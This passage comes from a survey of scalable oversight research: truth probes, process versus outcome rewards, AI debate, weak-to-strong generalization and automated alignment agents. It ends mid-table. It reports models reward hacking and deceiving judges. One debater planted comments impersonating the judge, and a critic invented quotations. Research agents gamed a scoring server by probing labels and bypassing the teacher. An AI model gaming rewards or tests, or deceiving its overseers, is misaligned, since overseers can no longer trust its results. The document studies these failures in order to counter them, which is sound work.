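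Canavan and colleagues tested that danger more directly. ICM took too much compute to run, so they used the simpler method of feeding predictions back as a stand-in, alongside CCS and other probes. Saying that a character agreed with one of two solutions to a mathematics problem, chosen at random, lowered the accuracy of most methods by more than ten percentage points. On the political claims, nearly every method followed political leaning more than accuracy. They also report in their summary, *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), that when they mixed mathematics with questions of political value, the stand-in for ICM marked every liberal answer as correct.

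Experiments have not yet confirmed or refuted ICM. Its results on the original tasks may be real, but no outside group has replicated them, and the most similar methods fail when something else is more prominent than truth.

### The problem that remains

The failure of CCS shows that consistency doesn't identify what a model knows, but it doesn't show that this knowledge can't be found. In 2022, Burns suggested that a model might contain only a few features that behave like truth, so people could list them and pick the right one. Farquhar and colleagues doubt this, because predicting internet text rewards a model for representing the beliefs of many different people, including political groups, cultures and believers in various superstitions. Each of these sets of beliefs can be as consistent as the model's own. Canavan and colleagues combined many probes, hoping that some would find the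 truth. This helped on the political claims but not reliably elsewhere.

Supervised methods avoid the ambiguity but need correct labels. Even a correct label reflects what people know, which may differ from what the model knows. Farquhar and colleagues consider it unclear which obstacle is worse. Weak supervision, which trains a strong model on labels from a less capable one, also tries to address the lack of good labels.

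Researchers could refute CCS because they could look up whether a film review was positive. Canavan and colleagues point out that people would have no answers to look up if they used such a method to catch an AI system breaking the law in ways they wouldn't otherwise notice, so the method could fail without anyone knowing.

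## Rewarding reasoning steps or final answers

When people can't check an answer, they may still be able to check the steps that led to it. Process supervision trains a system on judgements of its individual steps, while outcome supervision trains it on the final result. The bet was that process supervision is safer and that systems trained this way can stay competitive.

These claims are separate. A method that makes models better might not make them safer, and developers would be unlikely to use a safe method that made their models much worse.

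### The argument for supervising steps

According to *Thoughts on process-based supervision*, Karnofsky got the idea mainly from Paul Christiano. *The spectrum* (2022), part of a longer essay by the research organisation Ought called *Supervise Process, Not Outcomes*, argues for both claims. Ought starts from the problem that nobody can write down a goal such as "cause no side effects we would dislike if we understood them", so developers optimise measures of whether things seem good. If corrupting a sensor or an institution is the easiest way to raise such a measure, a capable enough system will eventually do it.

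Ought's alternative is to build systems from parts whose roles people understand and to train each part on how well it performs its role. This leaves no outcome measure to game, which Ought calls "safety by construction".

In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues at DeepMind (2022) give the example of an assistant that repeatedly interacts with the same users. If training rewards the users' total satisfaction, the assistant may learn to nudge them towards preferences that are easier to satisfy. If each action is instead rewarded only by a rating of that action, the assistant gets no reward for how it later changes users, so training doesn't favour changing them.

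Ought was less sure that such systems could compete. It expected them to do well at tasks like long-range forecasting, where outcomes arrive too late to train on. But developers can almost always improve a given metric by training the whole system on it, and this approach had already beaten more structured designs in vision and language processing. Ought called that history "the bitter lesson of outcomes winning", and hoped impressive results from process feedback might change researchers' tastes.

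### A wrong step with a right answer

Both kinds of supervision can use a reward model. An outcome reward model estimates the probability that a solution's final answer is correct. A process reward model estimates, for each step *t*, the probability pₜ that the step is correct given the question and the steps before it. To compare whole solutions, researchers often multiply these probabilities:

score = p₁ × p₂ × … × p_T,

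where *T* is the number of steps.

One of Uesato and colleagues' problems concerns a man who goes out three times a day and changes his face mask twice each time. How many masks does he use every two days? A model trained only on final answers gave the right number, 12, with a nonsensical second step:

| Step | Outcome label | Process label |
|---|---|---|
| 3 outings × 2 masks = 6 masks a day | Correct | Correct |
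| "there are 2 days in a day", so 6 × 2 = 12 masks | Correct | Incorrect |

Every step gets the same outcome label because the label depends only on the final answer, 12. An outcome reward model that had learned its labels perfectly would score this solution near 1. A process reward model might score the steps 0.97 and 0.10, which multiply to about 0.10. For a solution with a sensible second step, the scores might be 0.97 and 0.96, which multiply to about 0.93.

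Multiplying has a drawback, since it counts against long solutions. Ten steps at 0.98 each score 0.82, and twenty score 0.67.

### Two experiments in mathematics

Uesato and colleagues compared the two approaches on GSM8K's school mathematics problems, using a 70-billion-parameter model. For outcome supervision, they repeatedly had the model write many solutions and trained it on those that reached the right answer. For process supervision, they trained it to imitate complete solutions written by people. They also trained both kinds of reward model, paying people to mark the first major mistake in each of 1,560 solutions.

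At test time, the model generated 96 solutions to each problem, and either a majority vote or a reward model selected the final answer. Among solutions with the right final answer, the last column of the table gives the share in which people found a wrong step.

| Training | Answer chosen by | Wrong answers | Right answers with flawed reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
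| Human solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Final answers | Outcome reward model | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Human solutions | Outcome reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Human solutions | Process reward model | 14.1% | 3.5% |

Models trained with outcome supervision got nearly as many answers right as those trained with process supervision, and needed far less labelling, but their reasoning was more often flawed. The figures for flawed reasoning are noisy, because they rest on 200 problems per model and the raters often disagreed. The 19.8% figure would be 7.9% if both raters had to object, and 31.7% if one objection were enough.

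Oddly, the outcome reward model's predictions matched the process labels on 85% of steps but matched its own training labels on only 77%. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a correct step was easier for the model to learn than working out the answer. When they used each reward model for reinforcement learning, starting from the model trained on human solutions, the results were almost identical. They warn that this may be specific to mathematics, where bad reasoning seldom leads to a right answer.

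Six months later, *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI, 2023) found a clear advantage for process supervision. The researchers used GPT-4, a harder set of problems called MATH, and about 800,000 human labels on the steps of 75,000 solutions. People labelled each solution only up to its first mistake, so the only extra information process supervision gave was the location of that mistake in wrong solutions.

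GPT-4 wrote 1,860 solutions to each of 500 test problems, and the process reward model picked a correct one 78.2% of the time. The outcome reward model did only slightly better than a majority vote, and the process reward model's lead grew with the number of solutions to choose from. On 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, which GPT-4 can't have seen in training, the process reward model got 72.9% right, the outcome reward model 63.8% and majority voting 61.3%.

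The two large reward models had learned from different solutions, so the comparison wasn't quite fair. Lightman and colleagues therefore trained small reward models on identical solutions, which the large process reward model labelled in place of humans. Process supervision did better than outcome supervision at every amount of data. The gap was smallest when there was little data, which may explain why Uesato and colleagues had found hardly any difference in how often final answers were correct.

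*Math-Shepherd* (2023) found the same ranking on open models, using automatic labels instead of human ones. The advantage of process reward models in choosing among finished math solutions has therefore held up outside OpenAI.

Safer methods often reduce performance, an effect known as the "alignment tax", which Ouyang and colleagues had measured in InstructGPT. Lightman and colleagues found that process supervision, the supposedly safer method, performed better. They called this a negative alignment tax and hoped it would encourage developers to adopt the method.

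Their experiment measured only the performance half of that claim. They called process supervision "inherently safer" based on an argument like Ought's. They also never trained GPT-4 against either reward model, so it could not have learned to exploit one. Their closest evidence came from the easiest problems, where the outcome reward model did slightly worse as the number of solutions grew, because a larger pool was more likely to contain a wrong solution that it scored highly. The process reward model did not show this decline.

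### DeepSeek-R1

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek relied on final answers to train its reasoning model R1. For the first version, R1-Zero, simple rules determined the rewards without judging the reasoning itself. A program checked whether the answer to a mathematics problem matched the known one, or whether code passed its tests, and a second reward trained the model to put its reasoning between tags.

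For each question, the model wrote 16 answers, and training compared each answer's reward rᵢ with the rest of the group:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group).

Training makes answers with a positive Aᵢ more probable and those with a negative Aᵢ less probable. If 4 of the 16 answers are right and earn 1 while the others earn 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so Aᵢ is about +1.73 for each right answer and −0.58 for each wrong one. Aᵢ applies to the whole answer, so the solution about face masks would be reinforced, including its mistake about a two-day day.

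R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME 2024, a math competition for strong American school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. DeepSeek had skipped the usual training on human solutions because it suspected that human ways of reasoning would limit the model. That suspicion is nearly the opposite of Ought's view.

The company tried process reward models early on and gives three reasons for dropping them. First, a single step is hard to define in general reasoning. Second, it is hard to tell whether a step is correct, since automatic labels may be poor and human labels don't scale. Third, a model trained against a learned judge of steps will exploit the judge's errors, and retraining the judge takes more computing and complicates the process.

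DeepSeek agrees that process reward models are good at choosing among finished answers, but found the benefit too small to justify the extra computation in large-scale reinforcement learning. It gives no figures for its attempt and says the failure doesn't prove the approach can't work.

R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. DeepSeek first trained R1 on thousands of readable examples and later added a reward for staying in one language. This reward made the reasoning easier for people to follow but slightly lowered performance. After further training, R1 reached 79.8% on AIME.

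### Process rewards as a supplement

Other groups have since seen models exploit process rewards. In *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents* (2025), the process reward kept rising during training while the share of tasks the model completed peaked and then fell, much as in Gao and colleagues' experiments on overoptimisation. *Stop Summation* (2025) describes a scoring method that unintentionally penalised solutions with many steps. The model learned to write everything as a single step, so the reward model had no intermediate steps to check. Adding a reward for correct final answers helped, but training still collapsed when the researchers doubled the weight of the process rewards. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) rates rewards based on known answers as the hardest to game and warns that process rewards can encourage wordy, empty steps.

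Process rewards have come back in 2026, usually in methods where the final answer determines how step scores are used. *VeriGate* (2026) uses an outcome check to determine when step scores count. *Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Reasoning Steps in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) scores solutions relative to others with the same outcome. If three wrong solutions get step scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, subtracting their average leaves 0.1, 0 and −0.1, so a wrong solution no longer earns a large reward just for being fluent. This method improved accuracy on several mathematics benchmarks.

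*Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a model without step labels by rewarding it for correctly judging whether a whole solution is right. This training also makes the model better at checking individual steps. Uesato and colleagues had found something similar with their outcome reward model in 2022.

DeepSeek has also returned to judging reasoning for proofs, where a correct final answer isn't enough. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) trains one language model to find faults in whole proofs and uses its verdicts to train the model that writes the proofs. A further check tests whether the reported faults are real. As the proofs get harder, DeepSeek uses more computing power to check them and improves the checker with the results, without human labels. Researchers have also extended step checking to medicine and science. For example, *BioPRM* (2026) applies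 it to laboratory protocols in biology.

These results narrow the competitiveness claim. Process supervision helps to select answers and can improve training as a supplement, but outcome rewards became the main way to train reasoning models on problems with checkable answers. This is much weaker evidence about forecasting or policy, where Ought most wanted to use process supervision. DeepSeek considers reinforcement learning an open problem for tasks without a reliable check.

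### The safety claim

The new combinations also give up much of what was supposed to make process supervision safe. Ought's argument depends on not optimising for outcomes, but a model is still optimising for them if its step scores count only when the final answer is right. The step labels can also depend on outcomes. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) notes that it is often unclear whether a single action by an agent was correct, so developers estimate this from the eventual outcome. If manipulating a user leads to a good result, such labels would mark the manipulation as a good step.

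To test the safety claim directly, researchers would train similar models with each kind of supervision on tasks where manipulation or tampering increases reward, then compare how often the models do either. School mathematics is unsuitable for this test because there is no user to manipulate and wrong reasoning rarely helps. Uesato and colleagues make this point themselves, and list the argument about tampering among those that nobody had yet tested.

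The closest thing to such a test is *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Training rewards each action only with an overseer's immediate approval. The overseer may consider where the action is likely to lead, but what happens later never changes the reward. The paper reports that this can reduce multi-step reward hacking, where an early action sets up an undeserved reward later. Its environments included writing programs along with their tests, deciding on loan applications, and simple grid worlds. The results are evidence for the safety argument, but they come from settings the researchers built for the purpose, whereas the competitiveness claim was tested by training a leading model at full scale.

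The exploited process rewards are some evidence against rewarding steps, because they show that a model can exploit the judge of its steps even when the outcome measure is removed. They don't refute the argument about tampering, since a model that pads its mathematics isn't manipulating anyone. Judging steps also requires understanding the work. Uesato and colleagues point out that a program can optimise a computer chip's layout by measuring its area and power consumption, while supervising the process would take detailed expert knowledge of chip design.

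Even a good judge of written steps sees only what the model writes, which may not be how it reached the answer. In 2023 OpenAI researchers recommended rewarding the chain of thought directly because this seemed safer, but in 2026 the company said, as reassurance, that it had put no significant direct pressure on GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought.

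## Debate as help for a weaker judge

People may not understand a much more capable system's work well enough to judge its steps. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed using a second, equally capable system to help. Two models argue for opposing answers, and a judge weaker than either decides who is right. The bet was that lying in such a debate is harder than refuting a lie, so the judge can reach the truth on questions far beyond the judge's own ability. Researchers have since tested this many times, but the results have not settled whether it is true.

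### One path through the argument

Two models, Alice and Bob, each answer the same question. They then take turns making short statements, and a judge picks the winner based on who said the most true and useful things. Reinforcement learning makes both models better at winning. The debates are needed only for training, and afterwards the model can answer questions directly.

Irving and colleagues give the example of choosing a holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited one takes only two weeks. Each debater attacks what the other has just said, so the judge sees a single path through a huge tree of possible arguments rather than a full list of reasons for and against each place. If both debaters play well, the outcome of that path is evidence about the whole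 tree.

The theory behind this treats the judge as a computer program. Let H(q, x, y) be 1 if the judge sides with Alice on question *q* after she says *x* and Bob replies *y*, and 0 if the judge sides with Bob. Alice can be sure of winning if

there is an *x* such that, for every *y*, H(q, x, y) = 1.

Each further statement in a debate adds another "there is" or "for every" to the question. Irving and colleagues proved that with perfect play and enough rounds, a judge limited to quick calculations can settle any problem in PSPACE, the problems a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. A judge who only checks a single proposed answer is limited to NP, the problems whose answers are quick to check.

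Counting prime numbers shows how this works. Suppose Alice claims that there are seven primes below 16, when there are six. She has to say how many are below 8 and how many are above. If she correctly says four for the lower half, she must claim three for the upper half, which has only two (11 and 13). Bob points to the upper half, and Alice has to split it again. After four splits, she is claiming that a single number, such as 15, is prime. The judge only has to check that her counts add up and whether that number is prime. A range of a billion numbers would take about 30 splits.

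In the first experiment, the judge was an image classifier that saw only the few pixels that the debaters chose from an image of a handwritten digit. Debate raised its accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9% with six pixels, and from 48.2% to 85.2% with four. The debaters couldn't lie about a pixel, though, and the judge lacked information rather than ability.

### Obfuscated arguments

The theorem assumes debaters with unlimited computing power. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) described what happened when people debated physics questions under rules based on the 2018 proposal. Barnes and Christiano found ways to stop several dishonest tactics. For example, some debaters used an ambiguous phrase and later chose whichever meaning suited them. So the new rules let an opponent question a copy of the debater saved at the moment of the statement, which wouldn't know what was said afterward.

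Researchers found no fix for a tactic they called the obfuscated argument, in which the dishonest debater builds a long argument that contains a mistake, but neither side knows where the mistake is. Their simplest example concerns RSA-2048, a very large number that is known not to be prime, though nobody can find its factors. The honest debater uses a standard test to show that it is not prime. The dishonest one picks some number *X* and claims that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below *X* and none above it. One of these claims must be false, but neither debater can tell which without finding the factors.

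Barnes and Christiano think a judge could probably see through that example. The physics arguments were harder to tell from honest ones, which were also long and could fail because of one bad step. If one of an argument's thousand steps is wrong and the judge has time to check ten at random, they have a 1% chance of finding it. The honest debater can only insist that there is a mistake somewhere, and a dishonest debater can say the same about a sound argument.

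They concluded that they had been too optimistic about debate. A judge could trust an argument only if it was short enough for the debaters to find any flaw, or robust enough to stay correct unless many steps were wrong. They believed that there are many important decisions that arguments of either kind can't justify.

Theorists have since made some progress. According to *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026), prover-estimator debate, a 2025 scheme, lets an honest debater win with about as much computing as a dishonest one, under certain stability assumptions. These assumptions seem close to the exception for robust arguments, so the result may not cover the cases that worried Barnes and Christiano most. The paper also points out that a model could debate honestly and still pursue a hidden aim, such as leaking information through the transcript. More encouragingly, *Debate is efficient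 with your time* (2026) proves that, in theory, a human judge needs to inspect very little of a transcript, even for complex problems.

### Debates about a hidden story

The first tests in ordinary language used hard multiple-choice questions about long texts. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues had people who knew a text write one argument for the right answer and one for a wrong answer. Judges who hadn't read the whole text then chose between them, and the arguments didn't help. The group then added a round of counter-arguments in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), but judges still did about as well without any arguments.

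These debates were very short, and the judges could skim the text within a time limit, so the judges depended less on the debaters. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, hid the story from the judges. Their skilled human debaters could quote passages from it, and the judges could join the discussion. This time judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for one answer and the judge asks questions. The adviser had to defend the wrong answer half the time, and *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that many of the judges' mistakes happened because the adviser obscured the relevant evidence.

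In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan, Hughes and colleagues replaced the human debaters with language models and again hid the text. Debates between strong models helped weaker judges, and making the debaters more persuasive made the judges more accurate. The bet predicts this, because persuasiveness should help the honest side more if lies are easier to refute than to defend.

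Also in 2024, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues tested debate beyond reading comprehension in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, using language models as judges on mathematics, coding, logic and questions with images. Debate's gains over consultancy were smaller on these tasks, according to *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026). When nothing was hidden from the judge, debate didn't consistently beat letting the judge answer alone, as *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) points out.

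### The choice of comparison

Much of the disagreement comes from what researchers compare debate with. Suppose a judge always believes an adviser. If the adviser is free to choose an answer and is right 90% of the time, the judge is also right 90% of the time. If researchers make the adviser defend the wrong answer half the time, the judge is right only 50% of the time. A debate that leaves judges right 75% of the time is better than the second arrangement but worse than the first.

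Forcing an adviser to lie is a reasonable way to model an untrustworthy system, but it makes consultancy look worse than it would in ordinary use with a good model. Open consultancy instead lets the adviser choose which answer to defend. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports a failed attempt to improve on open consultancy and says the researchers knew of no public test in which another method did better, at least with human judges and a modern leading model as the adviser.

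Debate's advantage shrinks when the judge can read the passage, which suggests that the debaters had been helping partly by finding the right quotation. Finding quotations is useful when a document is too long for anyone to read, but a judge who has all the evidence and can't understand it needs a different kind of help.

Elasky and colleagues therefore used open consultancy as the baseline and hid only the correct answer. One model proposed and defended a solution to a programming or logic problem, and a critic could agree or disagree. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct. The table shows how often each debater and judge solved the problems alone, and how much the critic improved the judge's macro-F1, a score that gives equal weight to recognising correct and wrong solutions.

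| Task | Debater (solves alone) | Judge (solves alone) | Gain from debate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B (73.7%) | Qwen3.5-35B (65.2%) | 14.0 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B (65.2%) | Qwen3-4B (52.0%) | −0.2 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B (67.7%) | gpt-oss-20B (59.0%) | 1.4 |
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro (62.5%) | Gemini 3 Flash (12.5%) | 14.0 |
| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6 (60.5%) | Claude Opus 4.5 (28.8%) | 15.7 |

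Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. Five pairs of models are too few to establish this as a rule, and a simpler prompt halved the gain in the first row. Almost all the benefit came from the critic's first statement, and removing the later rebuttals made no measurable difference. This fits poorly with the theory, in which debate's extra power comes from additional rounds.

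### People and models as judges

Carro and colleagues tested human judges on questions outside their expertise, such as whether there are safety concerns about mirror life, a hypothetical form of life built from mirror-image molecules. One copy of Claude Opus 4.5 defended a true statement and another defended a false one. The share of judges who chose the true statement rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it. With a single adviser assigned to defend either statement, the share went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

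This is probably the best evidence that debate can help people who lack knowledge, rather than people who lack access to a document. But 57.6% accuracy is not far above the 50% expected from guessing, and the adviser in the comparison again sometimes had to argue for something false. A weighted vote across several people's judgements worked better, raising accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%.

Language model judges benefited less consistently from the same debates. Accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4% with GPT-5.2 as the judge but fell from 85.3% to 78.9% with Claude Sonnet 4, though the fall could be due to chance. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) had models work through their disagreement together instead of competing. The weakest judges did 6.3% better with this format than with debate, while two stronger ones did slightly worse. The weakest judges may find adversarial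 exchanges hard to follow.

### Training models to win

In most of these experiments, the debaters were existing models prompted to argue. The original proposal was to train debaters to win, which gives them much more opportunity to discover what fools the judge. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) did this for reading comprehension in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* and found that judges became more accurate as the debaters grew stronger.

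In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model on competition mathematics using reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). The feedback came from a judge, a smaller and weaker model that was not trained during the experiment. One debater, Alice, wrote a solution, and the other, Bob, criticised it. The judge then voted eight times on whether Alice's final answer was correct. Alice's reward was the share of votes in her favour, and Bob's was one minus that share.

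In the baseline without Bob, Alice soon learned to exploit the judge. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of her solutions contained comments that impersonated the judge or a critic. Her reward kept rising while her accuracy fell. With Bob present, accuracy peaked at 74.7% on new problems instead of 72.6%, and then stayed there. Rewarding Alice directly for correct answers gave 77.3%, so debate recovered

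(74.7 − 72.6) / (77.3 − 72.6) ≈ 45%

of the gap. The stability matters more than the two extra points, because a developer without an answer key wouldn't know when to stop training.

The debates themselves were less reassuring. In early trials without a word limit, Bob won nearly every time by writing at great length. When the researchers weakened the judge, Bob invented quotations and falsely claimed that Alice had misread the problem, and the judge often believed him. Letting Alice reply partly offset this. Kenton and colleagues think that critics will learn to exploit the judge unless the rules restrain them. They report that a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues also improved the solver's accuracy, but that its critic learned to win with spurious objections.

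Kenton and colleagues found that Bob learned to judge solutions well when rewarded for judging them correctly himself, but improved only slowly when rewarded for convincing the judge of the correct verdict. Finding the correct verdict was evidently easier than getting a weaker judge to accept it.

### A wider gap in ability

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, asked how oversight changes as the gap between judge and debater grows. They used Elo ratings, which come from chess, and gave each model one rating for general ability and others for its skill as a judge and as a debater. The judge's predicted chance of success is

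p = 1 / (1 + 10^((D − J)/400)),

where *D* is the debater's rating and *J* is the judge's. Equal ratings give 50%, and a judge 100 points behind succeeds about 36% of the time.

On three of four sets of questions, more capable models were better judges but hardly more successful debaters. This suggests that added ability helps the overseer more than the liar, which is good news for the bet. The researchers then estimated how well a chain of models, each overseeing a stronger one, would work across a gap of 400 points in general ability. The estimated success rate was 51.7% for debate and 9.4% to 13.5% for three other oversight games.

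However, the comparison makes debate look better than it should. Engels and colleagues note that a judge who picks a side at random in a debate is right 50% of the time, while a random player almost never wins the other games. Their models also spanned only 274 points of general ability, so the figure for a 400-point gap is an extrapolation. That figure gives little reason to think that debate would work across a gap that large.

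### Why the central claim is still open

Debate's clearest successes in reading comprehension depended on a judge who couldn't see the text. A debater could settle many of those questions by quoting the right sentence, which the judge could understand. A superhuman debater might instead rely on concepts the judge can't follow, or on an argument with thousands of steps. Questions about a short story give a dishonest debater little room to hide a mistake that the honest one can't find, so these experiments barely test the problem of obfuscated arguments.

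Some evidence also suggests that truth's advantage could shrink. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) found that language models were as persuasive for false claims as for true ones when people had little confidence in their initial answer. Truth also had a smaller advantage when the persuader was a model than when it was a person, possibly because the models were more persuasive in general. The study used single persuaders rather than debates, so it didn't test whether an honest opponent could restore the advantage.

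A more decisive experiment would train debaters for a long time on questions whose answers the judge can't check even with all the evidence. The researchers would need reliable answers from another source, such as formal proofs that they withhold from the debaters and judge. They would let the dishonest side make arguments of any length, and compare the judge's accuracy after a debate with its accuracy alone and with an adviser free to choose which answer to support. Then they would repeat the experiment with stronger debaters and the same judge. If accuracy kept rising, the bet would have passed a test close to its original purpose. If accuracy fell towards chance, the problem that Barnes and Christiano found would look fundamental. Mathematics would be the easiest place to start, but Kenton and colleagues think it matters most whether debate works on fuzzy tasks, where Jan Leike, an alignment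 researcher, has reported little progress.

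## Weak supervisors and automated alignment researchers

Debate tries to give a weak judge more help. Another approach leaves the supervisor without that help and relies on what the stronger model already knows. Suppose a person labels thousands of answers and gets some wrong. A strong model trained on those labels might copy the mistakes. The bet is that it can instead work out what the person was trying to label and do it better than they could, an effect known as weak-to-strong generalization.

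This bet led to a second one, that researchers can score some alignment work well enough for AI agents to do it. Weak-to-strong research suits agents because every method they try gets a single score. In April 2026 Anthropic reported giving agents this problem, and in August it published a larger study in which agents trained ten kinds of bad behaviour out of models.

### A small model in place of a person

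Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI tested the first bet in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023). They had no superhuman model to supervise, so they used a small model in place of the human supervisor and a much larger model in place of the superhuman one. They fine-tuned the small model on correct labels, had it label new examples, and fine-tuned the large model on those labels, mistakes included. They also fine-tuned another copy of the large model on correct labels to estimate the best it could do.

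Their measure is the performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (weak-to-strong − weak) / (strong ceiling − weak),

where "weak" is the small model's accuracy, "weak-to-strong" is the large model's accuracy after training on the small model's labels, and "strong ceiling" is its accuracy after training on correct labels.

If these are 60%, 75% and 90%, PGR is (75 − 60) / (90 − 60) = 0.5. A large model that did no better than its teacher would score 0, and one that reached the ceiling would score 1. PGR becomes very sensitive when the two models' accuracies are close. With a weak accuracy of 88% and a ceiling of 90%, a difference of one percentage point in the large model's accuracy changes PGR by 0.5.

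Burns and colleagues had reason to hope the student would do more than imitate its teacher, because a model that can write complicated code probably already represents whether code does what the user asked. The teacher would only need to bring out that knowledge. But the training rewards imitation, and with unlimited data the student would learn to predict its teacher's answers, including the mistakes.

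### Language tasks, chess and reward models

The experiments used models from the GPT-4 family, the largest of which took about ten million times as much compute to train as the smallest. The student outperformed its teacher in nearly every case, but by how much depended heavily on the task.

| Task | Gap recovered by plain fine-tuning | What helped |
|---|---|---|
| 22 sets of yes-or-no language questions | Over 20%, and often over 50% for the largest students | Rewarding the student's confidence in its own answers |
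| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the smallest teachers, over 40% for some small gaps | Going through models of intermediate size |
| Predicting which ChatGPT answer people prefer | About 10%, almost never over 20% | First training the student on the text of the answers |

The biggest improvement came from adding a term to the loss that rewards the student for being confident in its own predictions, even when they contradict the teacher's labels. With the smallest teacher and the largest student, this raised the median PGR on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%, but it made small students slightly worse. In chess, Burns and colleagues had the small model teach a somewhat larger one, which then labelled examples for the next. The same method barely helped on the language tasks and didn't improve preference prediction.

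The claim in OpenAI's *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2023) that a GPT-2-level model could elicit most of GPT-4's capabilities applies to the language tasks, where the method worked best. The method did worst at predicting preferences, which is what a reward model does in RLHF and so the closest of the three kinds of task to real alignment training. Extra training on the text of the answers raised the performance gap recovered (PGR) there by only 10 to 20 percentage points. Burns and colleagues concluded that RLHF would probably scale poorly to superhuman models without further work.

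Students also learned their teachers' mistakes. When the gap between student and teacher was large, the student's accuracy on preferences often rose at first and then fell before finishing one pass through the training data. Stopping at the peak would have added about five percentage points to PGR, but finding the peak requires correct labels.

More surprisingly, larger students copied fewer of their teachers' errors than smaller ones did. This is encouraging, but it may not carry over to human teachers. A model trained on a large part of what people have written should be very good at predicting human mistakes, whereas these students had no comparable training for predicting a small model's mistakes. The tasks may also have been too easy, since the training text probably contained many similar questions that people had answered correctly. It would not contain such answers to questions that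 require superhuman knowledge. Burns and colleagues partly addressed this by testing an image model whose initial training used no labels, and it still did considerably better than its weak teacher.

Experiments have narrowed the first bet. Its proposers concede that simply training a strong model on a weak supervisor's labels leaves much of the model's ability unused, and none of their remedies worked in every setting. The weaker claim, that a strong model usually outperforms its weak supervisor, has so far held up. Anthropic later got modest positive scores from similar methods on open models, but this isn't an independent replication because Jan Leike and Jan Hendrik Kirchner worked on both projects.

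### Nine agents and one score

Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, gave the problem to nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6. Each agent could propose a method, train models with it, and send the models' predictions to a server that returned a PGR. The agents shared their findings and code. The teacher was a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters, and the student was a Qwen model with 4 billion. The main task was again to predict which of two chat answers people preferred.

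Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four earlier methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, working a combined 800 hours at a cost of about $18,000.

The people tuned existing methods while the agents could invent new ones, so their tasks weren't quite the same. The agents could also ask for a score as often as they liked, which, as Wen and colleagues acknowledge, in effect turned the test set into a validation set. Some agents trained the same method with many random starting values and kept the highest-scoring result. Others worked out the right label for an example by changing that one prediction and seeing whether the score went up.

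On two other tasks, the agents found ways to ignore the teacher. They judged whether a program was correct by running it, and one agent judged answers to mathematics problems by picking whichever answer came up most often. The researchers had not predicted these tricks, and when they patched the environment, the agents found new ones. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the team detected and disqualified such entries.

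The legitimate methods were often simple, and one of them reused CCS. CCS separates true answers from false ones but doesn't identify which group is which, so the agent chose the labeling that agreed with the weak teacher on most examples. It then gave more weight to examples on which the probe and the teacher agreed, and adjusted the student to give consistent answers when the two options were swapped. This method reached a PGR of 0.93. At least on this dataset, even a weak teacher can apparently identify which group is true.

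To test whether the methods worked elsewhere, the researchers applied two that the agents had developed on chat data to mathematics and code. They could retune the settings but not change the methods. The better one scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code, about twice the best human-tuned result for code. The other scored 0.75 on mathematics but reduced performance on code, because it relied on the student's untrained judgement, which was poor on code.

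A trial on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production systems was less successful, with a gain of half a percentage point, which is within the noise. Anthropic calls the method in this trial the agents' most effective, but according to the technical write-up its PGR was 0.78, well below the best methods' scores. The trial is therefore little evidence of how the best methods would do at that scale. Wen and colleagues suspect that they failed to elicit Sonnet 4's knowledge of the answers, but they also say that the agents' ideas tend to exploit peculiarities of the models and data they were developed on.

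### Ten failures in small models

Chen, Wen and Kirchner moved from one problem to ten in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026). For each kind of misbehaviour, they chose a small open model that showed it and had five Claude Opus 4.8 agents look for training methods to reduce it. The last column of the table shows how much the best method reduced the misbehaviour.

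| Failure | What the model does | Model | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
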